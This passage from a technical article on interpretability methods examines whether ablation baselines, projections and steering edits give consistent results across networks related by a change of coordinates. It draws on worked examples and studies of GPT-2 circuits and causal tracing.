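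This change can be applied to an attention head's values if the layer has value and output biases. In the twin, the activation is (10, 1), the average is (6, −1) and the covariance is [6 3; 3 2]. The class difference is still (2, 0), because A does not change vectors along the first axis. A least-squares probe for the class has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which gives (2, −1) in the original and (2, −3) in the twin.

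| Intervention | Edited activation, original | Edited activation, twin | Output, original | Output, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | (10, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | (3, 2) | (6, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| Project out δ, baseline zero | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| Project out δ, baseline μ | (3, 4) | (6, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| LEACE | (4, 4) | (9, 1) | 8 | 8 |
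| Add δ | (7, 4) | (12, 1) | 11 | 11 |
| Add probe weights | (7, 3) | (12, −2) | 10 | 11 |

Projection around the mean fails because the two researchers measure different quantities, even though the baseline is right and both project out the same list of numbers, (2, 0). The original's researcher measures x₁, which is 2 above its average. The twin's researcher measures x′₁, which equals x₁ + x₂ + 1 and is 4 above its average, so the twin's edit moves the activation twice as far along δ. With zero as the baseline, the gap grows from 2 to 5 because both P and the baseline are now wrong. LEACE's matrix is a correct P, but with a baseline of zero it still gives different outputs in the two networks, 6 and 0.5.

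The outputs in the last row differ by only 1, but the interventions differ by more. Adding (2, −3) in the twin is the same as adding A⁻¹(2, −3) = (5, −3) in the original, whereas the researcher working on the original adds (2, −1). These vectors differ by (3, −2), most of which cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂.

The difference between the two networks can also disappear. For the activation (4, 2), projection around the mean gives 5 in both networks, and the same happens for every activation with x₂ = 2, including both class averages. A researcher who tested the projection only on the class averages would wrongly conclude that it does not depend on the coordinates.

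### The test in a real model

The comparison takes six steps.

1. Choose a site and draw A and t at random from the changes that the architecture allows there.
2. Adjust the weights and biases that write to the site and those that read from it.
3. Run both networks unedited on the same inputs and confirm that their outputs agree.
4. Compute the intervention from scratch in each network, using the same data, random seeds and settings.
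5. Run the edited networks on many inputs. Compare their outputs, and compare E′(T(x)) with T(E(x)) directly.
6. Compare the differences with those between the unedited networks, which show how much comes from rounding.

The change of coordinates should be drawn from the whole family that the architecture allows, but not from outside it. With a rotation and no shift, all seven interventions in the table would agree, so only reordering coordinates is a weak test for an attention head's values. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against requiring scores that compare layers to survive every invertible map. Gradient descent fits the directions of largest variance first, so training does not treat all directions alike. Networks trained from different starting points also had similar leading principal components (the directions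 in which activations vary most), which suggests that variance carries information. The paper also proved that a score that survives every invertible map cannot tell two layers apart when each has at least as many neurons as there are examples and the activations have full rank. The residual stream's normalization does not allow shears, so failing under a shear does not count against an edit of the stream.

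Sweeney sorts the modules around the residual stream into readers and writers. Under a signed permutation Q, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQ⁻¹ and keeps its bias. A matrix that writes to it becomes QW, and its bias b becomes Qb. The token embedding counts as a writer and the final output matrix as a reader. RMSNorm's gains are reordered but keep their signs, because the activation already carries the sign flips. A mistake here changes the unedited outputs, so the third step comes before any intervention.

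Networks with equal outputs can differ by more than a change of coordinates. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) builds wider versions of ReLU networks with the same outputs by duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. Ablating one of the two copies removes half of the unit's original contribution. Repeating an ablation in these wider networks is a useful extra check on claims about the importance of single units, but it is stricter than the test above because the layer widths also change.

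#### Reading the differences

In Sweeney's check, 32-bit rounding changed the logits of correctly rewritten models by only about 10⁻⁴, so most failures should be easy to detect. A difference slightly above that level is harder to judge, particularly if A stretches some directions far more than others, because inverting such a matrix magnifies rounding error. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether such a difference is real, because only differences caused by rounding shrink by many orders of magnitude.

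A result of exactly zero is also suspect. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, a single-author preprint, made 50 rewritten copies of each of three image classifiers by rescaling hidden units with random factors between 0 and 2. The outputs stayed the same within measurement error. Armenta then compared each network with its copies using nine measures on 25,000 images. One measure, a distance for which zero is a perfect pass, returned zero for every pair because its solver had failed, and Armenta excluded it. None of the other eight gave the value expected for identical networks, though the one computed on the outputs came close. Linear CKA, for instance, gave 0.90 to 0.94 instead of 1.

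A researcher can guard against such failures by also testing an intervention that should fail, such as zero ablation at a site with a free shift. If that intervention passes too, something is wrong with the test.

If the result identifies particular coordinates by number, the researcher has to convert the numbers from one network's ordering to the other's before comparing them. Sweeney computed an attribution score for every coordinate in four language models and in rewritten copies of them. The ten highest-scoring coordinates in a model and its copy had no numbers in common, but all ten matched once Sweeney applied the known reordering.

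### Why the intervention has to be refitted

Neither of the two ways to transfer a fitted intervention to the twin tests the recipe, though either would take less work than fitting the intervention again.

One way is to apply the transformation law. The law holds for any b, P and v, so the edited outputs always agree. For example, the projection with baseline zero gave 4 and −1 in the table. The law gives it the baseline (1, −3) and the matrix [0 1; 0 1] in the twin, where it sends (10, 1) to (5, 1) and the output is 4, as in the original. The coordinate dependence disappears because the twin's researcher doesn't have to choose a baseline or decide what counts as perpendicular. Sweeney ran a check of this kind on steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama. The average error in the steering effect was below 3 × 10⁻⁵ for all three, although the vectors' ten largest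 coordinates had almost no numbers in common with those of the originals. This confirms the algebra and the code for adding a vector, but the result would have been the same for a random vector.

The other way is to copy the numbers unchanged, which fails even for an equivariant method like LEACE. If we copy the original's μ, δ and probe weights into the twin, LEACE sends (10, 1) to (2.5, 1) and the output is 1.5 instead of 8. Refitting LEACE in the twin gives 8.

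Refitting means applying the recipe to the twin from scratch, as a researcher would who had only the twin and did not know that another version existed. This repeats any choice that depends on the coordinates, such as a zero baseline, a length or a threshold, in the new coordinates, and the result can differ.

### Interventions with several steps

Most interventions come out of a pipeline: collect activations, reduce their dimension, fit a direction, normalize it, choose a layer, apply the edit. If every step is equivariant, so is the whole. Write F₁ and F₂ for two steps and g for the change of coordinates, acting on whatever object each step takes in or gives out. Then

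F₂(F₁(g·x)) = F₂(g·F₁(x)) = g·F₂(F₁(x))

and the argument extends to any number of steps. Yao and colleagues, who state this rule, add that if one step is not equivariant, a researcher must check the pipeline as a whole.

The comparison method in *SVCCA* (2017) discards low-variance directions, then uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find the linear combinations of the two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. As Kornblith and colleagues describe it, the method keeps just enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. They note that an invertible map leaves the result unchanged only if the retained subspace stays the same.

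In the two-dimensional example, reducing each network to its largest principal components before CCA gives different results for the original and its twin. The original's principal components have variances of 3 and 1, so the larger accounts for 75 percent of the total. The twin's have variances of about 7.6 and 0.4, so the larger accounts for 95 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the method keeps both components in the original but only one in the twin. Suppose a third network has a single unit that computes x₁ − x₂. Without the reduction, CCA finds a correlation of 1 between this network and each of the other two. With the reduction, the correlation is still 1 for the original but falls to 0.12 for the twin, because x₁ − x₂ lies mostly in the component that the method removed.

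The same step can make an intervention give different outputs in the two networks. Suppose a researcher keeps the components that explain 90 percent of the variance, sets the rest to their average, and applies LEACE to what remains. In the original network, the cutoff removes nothing and the output is 8, as before. In the twin, it leaves only one component, which differs between the classes. LEACE therefore replaces that component with its average, so the whole activation becomes μ′ and the output is 5.

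Less obvious steps can also make the two networks' outputs differ. Yao and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on the squared length of a probe's weights breaks equivariance under general invertible maps. This penalty adds a multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix in the probe's formula, and people often add the same term just to keep a matrix inversion stable. If we use Σ + I in place of Σ when computing w for LEACE, w becomes proportional to (3, −1) in the original and (1, −1) in the twin, and the outputs are 7.67 and 7. Stopping gradient descent early can have a similar effect, because by then it has mostly fitted the directions of large variance.

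The choice of which unit to edit can also depend on the coordinates. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a preprint on pruning, considers ranking the hidden units of a ReLU network by the variance of their activations. Suppose one unit has variance 4 and outgoing weights of length 1, and another has variance 1 and outgoing weights of length 3. A rule that replaces the lowest-variance unit with its mean picks the second. An equivalent network can triple the second unit's activation and divide its outgoing weights by 3. This raises the unit's variance to 9, so the rule picks the first unit instead. Mean ablation is equivariant, but the rule applies it to different units in the two networks. The preprint multiplies the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights, which gives 4 for the first unit and 9 for the second in both networks, so the first unit ranks lowest in both.

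An early step can also make a pipeline invariant when a later step alone is not. Kornblith and colleagues show that any score unchanged by rotations can be made unchanged by all invertible linear maps if each set of centred activations is first replaced with an orthonormal basis for the same span. Two such bases differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the score. Testing each step separately would therefore reject some pipelines that are invariant as a whole.

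When a pipeline fails the test, comparing intermediate results between the two networks shows where it fails. The twin's average should equal Aμ + t, its covariance AΣAᵀ and its class difference Aδ, and its probe weights should equal A⁻ᵀw up to a common factor. In the run with Σ + I, the averages, covariances and class differences match, and the first mismatch is in the probe weights. The weights (3, −1) should have become a multiple of (3, −4), but the twin's fit gave a multiple of (1, −1).

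## Choosing the value that replaces an ablated activation

When an ablation replaces everything at a site, P and v are both zero, so the only choice left is the baseline b. (Replacing a single direction also requires a metric, or a functional that fixes what to measure.) A recipe for b survives a change of coordinates T if following it in the twin gives T(b).

### Which changes each baseline survives

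Each row of the table maps the original's baseline into the twin with T(x) = Ax + t and compares the result with the baseline that the same recipe gives in the twin. For noise, the row compares covariance matrices.

| Baseline | Carried into the twin | Recipe followed in the twin | Largest family on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A0 + t = t | 0 | linear maps, without a shift |
| Mean | Aμ + t | average of Axᵢ + t = Aμ + t | affine maps |
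| Resampled value | T(x(ũ)) | x′(ũ) = T(x(ũ)) | any invertible map |
| Optimal constant | T(a*) | T(a*), by the argument below | any invertible map |
| Noise with covariance σ²I | σ²AAᵀ | σ²I | isometries |
| Noise with covariance cΣ | cAΣAᵀ | cΣ′ = cAΣAᵀ | affine maps |

An optimal constant is a value a that minimizes L(a), the average loss when the site holds a on every input. Let L′ be the same function for the twin. The rest of the twin computes the same output from T(a) as the rest of the original computes from a, so L′(T(a)) = L(a) for every a. T therefore maps the values that minimize L to those that minimize L′. Neither this argument nor the one for resampling assumes that T has the form Ax + t, so both also hold for nonlinear maps. The result for the mean requires an affine map, because in general only affine maps give the same point whether we average before or after applying them.

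The resampling row assumes that both researchers draw the same other input ũ. If they draw independently, they have to average over many draws for their results to agree. The optimal constant also may not be unique. In the seven-intervention example, y = x₁ + x₂ and the average output is 5. If the loss is the squared difference between the edited and unedited outputs, every constant with a₁ + a₂ = 5 is optimal, including the mean (3, 2). Two researchers could pick constants that do not correspond under the change of coordinates and still get the same outputs in this example. In a nonlinear network, equally optimal constants are only guaranteed to give the same average loss.

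The optimal constant has no formula in general, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* finds it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The mean is equivariant, but the gradient steps are not, because a gradient is a linear functional and adding it to an activation assumes the identity metric. If the search stops early, it can therefore give the two networks constants that do not correspond under the change of coordinates. Comparing the final losses of the two searches will reveal this.

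Adding Gaussian noise is a weaker intervention than the others because the edited activation x + ε still depends on the input. In the same example, noise with σ² = 1 in every direction gives the output a variance of 2 in the original and 1 in the twin, while noise with the data's covariance gives 6 in both. Noise with the same fixed variance in every direction survives isometries. Setting σ relative to the overall spread of the activations makes it survive similarities too, which a residual stream requires because its overall scale is arbitrary.

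Meng and colleagues published causal tracing in 2022 as a method for locating stored facts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes it as adding independent noise to each coordinate of the token embedding, with a standard deviation three times that coordinate's own. This method survives reordering the coordinates or rescaling them individually, but not mixing them. If the noise has one times each coordinate's standard deviation instead of three, the example's output has a variance of 4 in the original and 6 in the twin.

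### The zero point of an attention head

The shift that matters most in practice comes from the value bias. Because attention weights add up to 1, a head's value bias b_V contributes the same vector, W_O b_V, on every input. We can therefore set b_V to zero and add W_O b_V to the layer's output bias. This is the change of coordinates with A = I and t = −b_V.

Suppose the activation (5, 4) in the example is a head's averaged value and includes a value bias of (2, 1). Moving that bias into the rest of the network leaves the head with (3, 3), and the rest of the network then computes y = x₁ + x₂ + 3, which is still 9. Setting the head to zero gives 0 before the move and 3 after it, so the head appears to contribute 9 in one version and 6 in the other. Mean ablation gives 5 in both, because the mean shifts by the same bias, from (3, 2) to (1, 1).

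TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, makes this change by default in its older model loader, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. The loader's reference page lists an option called fold_value_biases, which replaces the layer's output bias b_O with b_O plus the sum of W_O b_V over the heads, and sets every b_V to zero. The reason given there is that the bias has nothing to do with any particular head. A second loading function, from_pretrained_no_processing, does not change the weights.

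Version 3 of TransformerLens changed the default. According to its migration guide, the new loader keeps the weights as Hugging Face distributes them. Users who want the old behaviour have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`, which moves the value biases and makes the other adjustments. A script that zero-ablates heads in GPT-2, which has value biases, can therefore report different effects before and after an upgrade, even though the unedited model assigns the same probabilities in both versions.

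A head can have three different zero points. LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias after normalizing, which W_V turns into another constant in every value. The reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes a separate option, fold_ln, that moves LayerNorm's bias into the value bias. If both options are on, the layer's output bias includes both constants. If only fold_value_biases is on, the output bias includes the constant from b_V, and the one from LayerNorm's bias stays in the head. For models without query, key and value biases, such as GPT-Neo, the library creates them to hold what LayerNorm's bias contributes.

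The other adjustments on the list do not affect zero ablation. The option center_writing_weights removes the component along (1, …, 1) from everything that writes to the residual stream, and LayerNorm discards that component anyway. Centring the final output matrix adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities do not change.

Ablating the whole attention output aˡ also avoids the ambiguity in most transformers, because the sum of the heads' outputs and b_O is the same however we divide the constant among them. But some architectures compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same residual stream. If both have output biases, we can move a constant from one bias to the other, so zero ablation of either output is ambiguous again.

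### Where zero is a sensible baseline

At most other sites, including ReLU hidden units, the allowed changes of coordinates keep zero fixed. Zero is also a value that ReLU units often take without intervention, because a unit outputs zero whenever its input is not positive.

Units that never switch off are an exception. If a unit's input z is positive on all the data, then ReLU(z + 5) = ReLU(z) + 5 there, so we can raise the unit's bias by 5 and adjust the next layer's bias to cancel the change. The two networks differ only on inputs that would have switched the original unit off. On this data the unit behaves like a linear one, so zero is as arbitrary a value for it as for a head's output.

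Zero is easiest to justify as a replacement value for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express an activation as a weighted sum of many directions, with most of the weights, called latents, equal to zero on any one token. A latent at zero stays at zero if the latents are reordered, or if it is multiplied by a positive factor and its direction is divided by the same factor. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents per layer, and chose for each layer the version whose number of nonzero latents per token was closest to 100. An average latent is thus zero on more than 99 percent of tokens.

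The mean would be a strange baseline for these latents because their activation function outputs either zero or a number above a learned threshold. If a latent has a threshold of 2 and outputs 5 on one token in a hundred and zero otherwise, its mean is 0.05, which it can never output.

An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so the experiment needs a rule for handling the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes the residual stream as x = decode(a) + e, where a holds the latents and e is the error on the unedited input. It then sets a latent to zero while holding e fixed, which subtracts exactly that latent's contribution from x. Recomputing e after the edit as x − decode(a), with the original x, would add that contribution back. The reconstruction left between 6 and 53 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and ablating latents does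 not affect what the network computes from that part.

Dropout also gives zero a meaning, because it sets random activations to zero during training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that the network then learns to treat zero as a missing value. The paper describes this as only partly helpful for interpretability, since dropout also leads the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes any one of them look less important.

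In the RMSNorm residual stream, every allowed change of coordinates leaves zero fixed, but zero is far from the activations the network normally produces. RMSNorm with gains of 1 rescales each of those to a length of √d (slightly less, because of the small constant in the denominator), while an activation of zero stays at zero. Zero also need not mean that a concept is absent. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue against treating the origin as the natural default, because activations without a behaviour can have a nonzero component along that behaviour's direction. Their experiments on refusal in language models support measuring from another reference point.

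### Arbitrary and off-distribution are different complaints

Critics of zero ablation often complain both that the zero point is arbitrary and that zeros can push a model well outside its normal range of activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) mention both complaints in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, attributing the first to earlier researchers, and make the second about Gaussian noise as well.

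A change of coordinates can turn a nearby zero into a distant one. To measure this we need a distance that does not itself depend on the coordinates, such as the squared Mahalanobis distance

(b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ)

which measures how far b is from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Its average over the data is d, which is 2 in the example. For b = 0 it is about 4.7 in the original and 38 in the twin of the previous section. The original's zero is only somewhat unusual, while the twin's corresponds to (−4, 3) in the original's coordinates, far from the data. With a free shift we could also choose t = −Aμ, which puts the mean at zero and makes zero ablation identical to mean ablation.

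At a site with a free shift, whether zero ablation takes the model off-distribution depends partly on the choice of coordinates. In an RMSNorm stream, it is a property of the network, because zero is at the same place relative to the data in every equivalent copy of the network.

A baseline that survives a change of coordinates can still be far from the data. The mean of two tight clusters is between them, where there may be no activations. The mean of activations on a sphere is inside the sphere. A resampled value is one that the network computed, but it came from another input and may conflict with the other activations from the current input.

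*Optimal ablation for interpretability* questions whether "off-distribution" is a useful standard for internal activations. Other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement produces a combination of values that is new to the network. The paper instead divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from a replacement that misrepresents the input, either as a different input or as something unlike any input.

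These categories are distinct from the older complaint that replacement values are unfamiliar to the network. An unfamiliar value does not spoof if the rest of the network treats it like the familiar one. Spoofing can also happen with a familiar value. For example, if a head that normally passes on the name "Mary" passes on "Nora" instead, the network may go on to answer a question about Nora.

### What the mean depends on

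A mean is equivariant only once the researcher has fixed what to average and where. For example, if a layer divides each activation by its length before using it, as RMSNorm does up to a constant factor, averaging before the division gives a different result from averaging after it. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) average to (4, 2), which normalizes to (0.89, 0.45). Normalizing them first gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which average to (0.8, 0.4).

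Those two results differ in length but point the same way, because both activations had length 5. If we replace (5, 0) with (10, 0), the normalized versions still average to (0.8, 0.4), but averaging first now gives (6.5, 2), which normalizes to (0.96, 0.29). Averaging before normalization gives longer activations more weight. Both sites are valid, so "mean ablation of this layer's input" could refer to either of two different experiments.

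Resampling does not have this problem. If we replace only what this layer reads, normalizing another input's activation gives the same value as taking that input's normalized activation. The optimal constant, however, depends on the site. A constant inserted before normalization can only give the layer an input of length 1, while one inserted after it can be any point, so the best constant after normalization does at least as well as the best one before.

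The choice of reference inputs matters more. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs and leave whatever is constant. They illustrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct account of the network is known in advance. One such network computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". In the program, one connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token.

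The positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection from another text changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys them. The connection therefore counts as part of the network's circuit, the set of parts needed for the task, under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study by Conmy and colleagues graded three search methods that resample against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and found that they missed parts of it. Miller and colleagues graded versions of the three methods adapted to work on connections against the circuit defined by resampling, and all three recovered it perfectly.

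They make the same point about indirect object identification (IOI), a common test in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. For researchers who take that as given and want to know how the model picks the right name, they recommend replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences.

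An ablation helps to define the task, but setting a head's activation to zero is an unreliable way to remove constant information, because how much it removes depends on how the weights divide the constant between the value bias and the layer's output bias. Replacing the activation with its mean over a wider set of inputs can remove the same information, and this survives every affine change of coordinates. We can remove the information that a name comes next by averaging over ordinary text, where one usually doesn't. We can remove information about position, as in the Tracr network, by averaging over positions as well as inputs.

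Even with the same broad kind of baseline, results can move a long way. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the standard IOI circuit, replaced every head outside it with its mean at each token position, taken over sentences with unrelated names. They reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the logit difference, the amount by which the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with several variations:

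- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher figures.
- Resampling gave lower figures than the mean. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, including those at which the circuit uses a head, lowered the figures again.
- The figure rose steadily with the number of sentences in the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

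The version closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, with connections and specific positions, had a median well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. These baselines disagree because they measure different things about the network. The disagreement doesn't come from a change of coordinates, since all of the baselines are equivariant.

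### Optimal ablation compared with the alternatives

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* asks how well the model could have done on a task without the component. Any replacement that is independent of the input removes the same information, so the paper attributes any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing. The optimal constant reaches this minimum. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss with the constant a. A random replacement that is independent of the input has a loss equal to the average of g over its possible values, which cannot be lower than the smallest value of g. This argument covers zero, mean and resample ablation.

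The experiment measured how much the loss rises when each attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small is ablated on IOI sentences. For the median component, the rise under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the rise under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the rise under resampling and 33.0 percent of the rise under mean ablation. The proof guarantees only that these figures cannot exceed 100 percent. If the paper's division into deletion and spoofing is right, most of the rise in loss under the usual ablations of this model came from the replacement value.

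GPT-2 has value biases, and moving them into the output bias could change the zero-ablation result for every head. The other three results would stay the same.

A better check on whether the optimal constant measures something useful is to compare it with counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. Counterfactual ablation limits spoofing because it keeps most of the sentence intact, but it only works for tasks where someone can write such matching sentences. Across components, the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. A researcher using zero ablation to find the most important heads would thus get a noticeably different list than with the other methods.

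For circuits, the paper searched for the best set of 1,000 connections under each kind of ablation. The circuit found with optimal constants had a loss 32 percent lower than the one found with counterfactual values, 62 percent lower than the one found with means, and 88 percent lower than the one found with resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand looks poor under the other ablations, where automatic search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 percent lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 percent lower.

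The paper also replaced the noise in causal tracing with a trained constant, which more clearly separated the layers that mattered from those that did not. In causal tracing, the experimenter hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the original values of a few layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability when a constant hid the subject. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2 percent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to contribute little, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise.

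An optimized baseline is a constant fitted to one task, one loss and one set of ablated components, so it has to be fitted again when any of these changes. The paper concedes that a fitted constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. It argues that this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms. That argument seems weaker for circuits than for single heads, because ablating thousands of connections gives the optimizer many constants to adjust together, and a low loss may then be due as much to the constants as to the circuit. Testing the fitted constants on sentences with a different structure would help to separate the two effects.

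### Zero and mean across five models

More recently, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much better agreement between replacing activations with zeros and with means. It identified circuits for six tasks in each of five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, ablated each circuit, and measured accuracy on all six tasks. This gave 180 accuracy drops for each way of finding circuits. For the mean ablations, it averaged each component's activation separately at each token position, over altered inputs from the task on which accuracy was measured.

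For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for both circuit-finding methods. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. The main conclusions also held under both baselines. Ablating a task's own head-and-MLP circuit did only slightly more damage to that task than ablating another task's circuit. For one method, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with means. For neuron circuits found by the same method, it was 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with means.

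Some individual results did change with the replacement value. The study defines a circuit's necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated than when a random set of the same size is ablated, divided by the original accuracy. For one of the methods, the necessity of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct fell from 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.36 with mean ablation.

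This result is compatible with the larger differences in GPT-2. The study ablated the circuit itself, often tens of heads and MLPs at once, and recorded only whether the answer was still right. Removing that much can make the answer wrong under either baseline. Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit and measured a difference between two scores, which responds to small changes. The study also kept its circuits fixed and changed only the ablation used to evaluate them, so it did not test whether a search using mean ablation would have selected the same components.

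The study's close agreement between zero and mean ablation may not carry over to GPT-2. The Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models it tested use RMSNorm and have no value biases, so no change of coordinates that their architecture allows can shift the zero point of a head or a hidden unit. Zero may still be far from the data in these models, but it isn't arbitrary the way it is for a GPT-2 head.

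## Removing a direction by projection

An instruction to remove the direction u fixes the line along which an activation moves, but not where on that line it stops. To settle that, a researcher also has to decide which displacements the edit leaves alone. In the seven-intervention example, the activation (5, 4) is displaced from the mean (3, 2) by (2, 2), and the class difference δ = (2, 0) lies along the first axis. There are many ways to split (2, 2) into a multiple of δ, which the edit removes, and a part that it keeps:

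| Displacements kept | Split of (2, 2) | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiples of (0, 1) | (2, 0) + (0, 2) | (3, 4) | 7 |
| multiples of (1, 2) | (1, 0) + (1, 2) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| multiples of (1, −1) | (4, 0) + (−2, 2) | (1, 4) | 5 |

The first row is ordinary projection around the mean, and the second is LEACE. The third keeps only displacements that do not change the output x₁ + x₂.

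### Orthogonal and oblique projections

In the matrix P = I − uwᵀ/(wᵀu), the kept displacements are those on which w reads zero, so choosing what to keep amounts to choosing w. Orthogonal projection makes this choice with a metric M, by setting w = Mu:

P = I − uuᵀM/(uᵀMu)

To remove k directions at once, put them in the columns of a matrix U:

P = I − U(UᵀMU)⁻¹UᵀM

Standard code sets the metric M to the identity. If the columns of U are also perpendicular and have length 1, the formula simplifies to I − UUᵀ, where the metric no longer appears.

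A projection is oblique if the part it keeps is not perpendicular to u, so whether a projection is oblique also depends on the metric. LEACE keeps multiples of (1, 2), which are not perpendicular to (2, 0) under the ordinary dot product but are perpendicular to it under Σ⁻¹. Every projection of this form is orthogonal under some metric.

For the result to survive a change of coordinates, M must transform as a metric, becoming A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, so that Mu transforms as a linear functional. Using the identity for M in both the original model and the twin satisfies this rule only if A is a rotation or reflection. If A also scales everything by a common factor, the rule gives a multiple of the identity, but the factor cancels in P, so using the identity still gives the correct projection.

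A metric computed from the data changes as it should. The twin's covariance is AΣAᵀ, and its inverse is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹. So does a metric computed from the network's outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. The twin has JA⁻¹, so JᵀJ becomes A⁻ᵀJᵀJA⁻¹. In the example J = (1, 1), which gives the third row of the table, and the twin's researcher also gets an output of 5. (JᵀJ assigns length zero to (1, −1), so it is not strictly a metric, but the projection only needs uᵀMu to be positive.)

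### Two separate faults

Projection through zero gives Px. Projection through the mean gives

μ + P(x − μ) = Px + u(wᵀμ)/(wᵀu)

The two results differ by the same multiple of u for every input. Projecting through zero is therefore equivalent to projecting through the mean and then steering along u by a constant amount. In the original network, the steering step moves the activation by (−3, 0), which is larger than the (−2, 0) move from projecting through the mean.

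| Metric | Baseline | Output, original | Output, twin | Coordinate changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | zero | 4 | −1 | rotations, reflections, common scaling |
| Identity | mean | 7 | 5 | the same, plus shifts |
| Σ⁻¹ | zero | 6 | 0.5 | any invertible linear map |
| Σ⁻¹ | mean | 8 | 8 | the same, plus shifts |

Two simpler twins separate the effect of the origin from the effect of the metric. The first has the shift (1, −3) but no shear. With the identity metric, projecting through zero gives 4 in the original network and 3 in this twin, while projecting through the mean gives 7 in both. The second has the shear but no shift. With Σ⁻¹ as the metric, projecting gives 6 in both networks, whether through zero or the mean. With the identity metric, projecting through the mean gives 7 in the original and 5 in the twin.

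### Sites where the identity metric is safe

Ordinary projection survives a change of coordinates when the allowed changes are rotations, reflections and a common scale factor, as in an RMSNorm residual stream. A LayerNorm stream also allows a shift along (1, …, 1), so a projection through zero there should first subtract the mean of u's coordinates from u. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues project out a difference-in-means vector and also add the same vector to activations. Yao and colleagues point out that these are different uses of one array. Both uses are valid, but the vector's length matters when it is added and cancels when it is projected out, so together the experiments do not establish quite as much as the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

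An edit that survives every allowed coordinate change may still measure the wrong thing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance of its residual stream. Suppose an ordinary coordinate has variance 1, an outlier has variance 10,000, and u = (1, 0.1). The outlier then supplies about 99 percent of the variance in uᵀ(x − μ). An orthogonal projection under the identity inner product therefore moves each activation along u by an amount that mostly reflects the outlier, and this remains true if the coordinates are rotated.

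One direction can be used at several layers under a change of coordinates, because the same A applies throughout the residual stream. But Belrose and colleagues found that covariance matrices differ more between layers that are further apart, even with the outliers removed. They also trained an affine map for each layer that converts its activations into the form the final layer uses. Applying one layer's map to a nearby layer caused only a modest loss, and the loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). A researcher who uses Σ⁻¹ as the metric should therefore estimate it at each layer.

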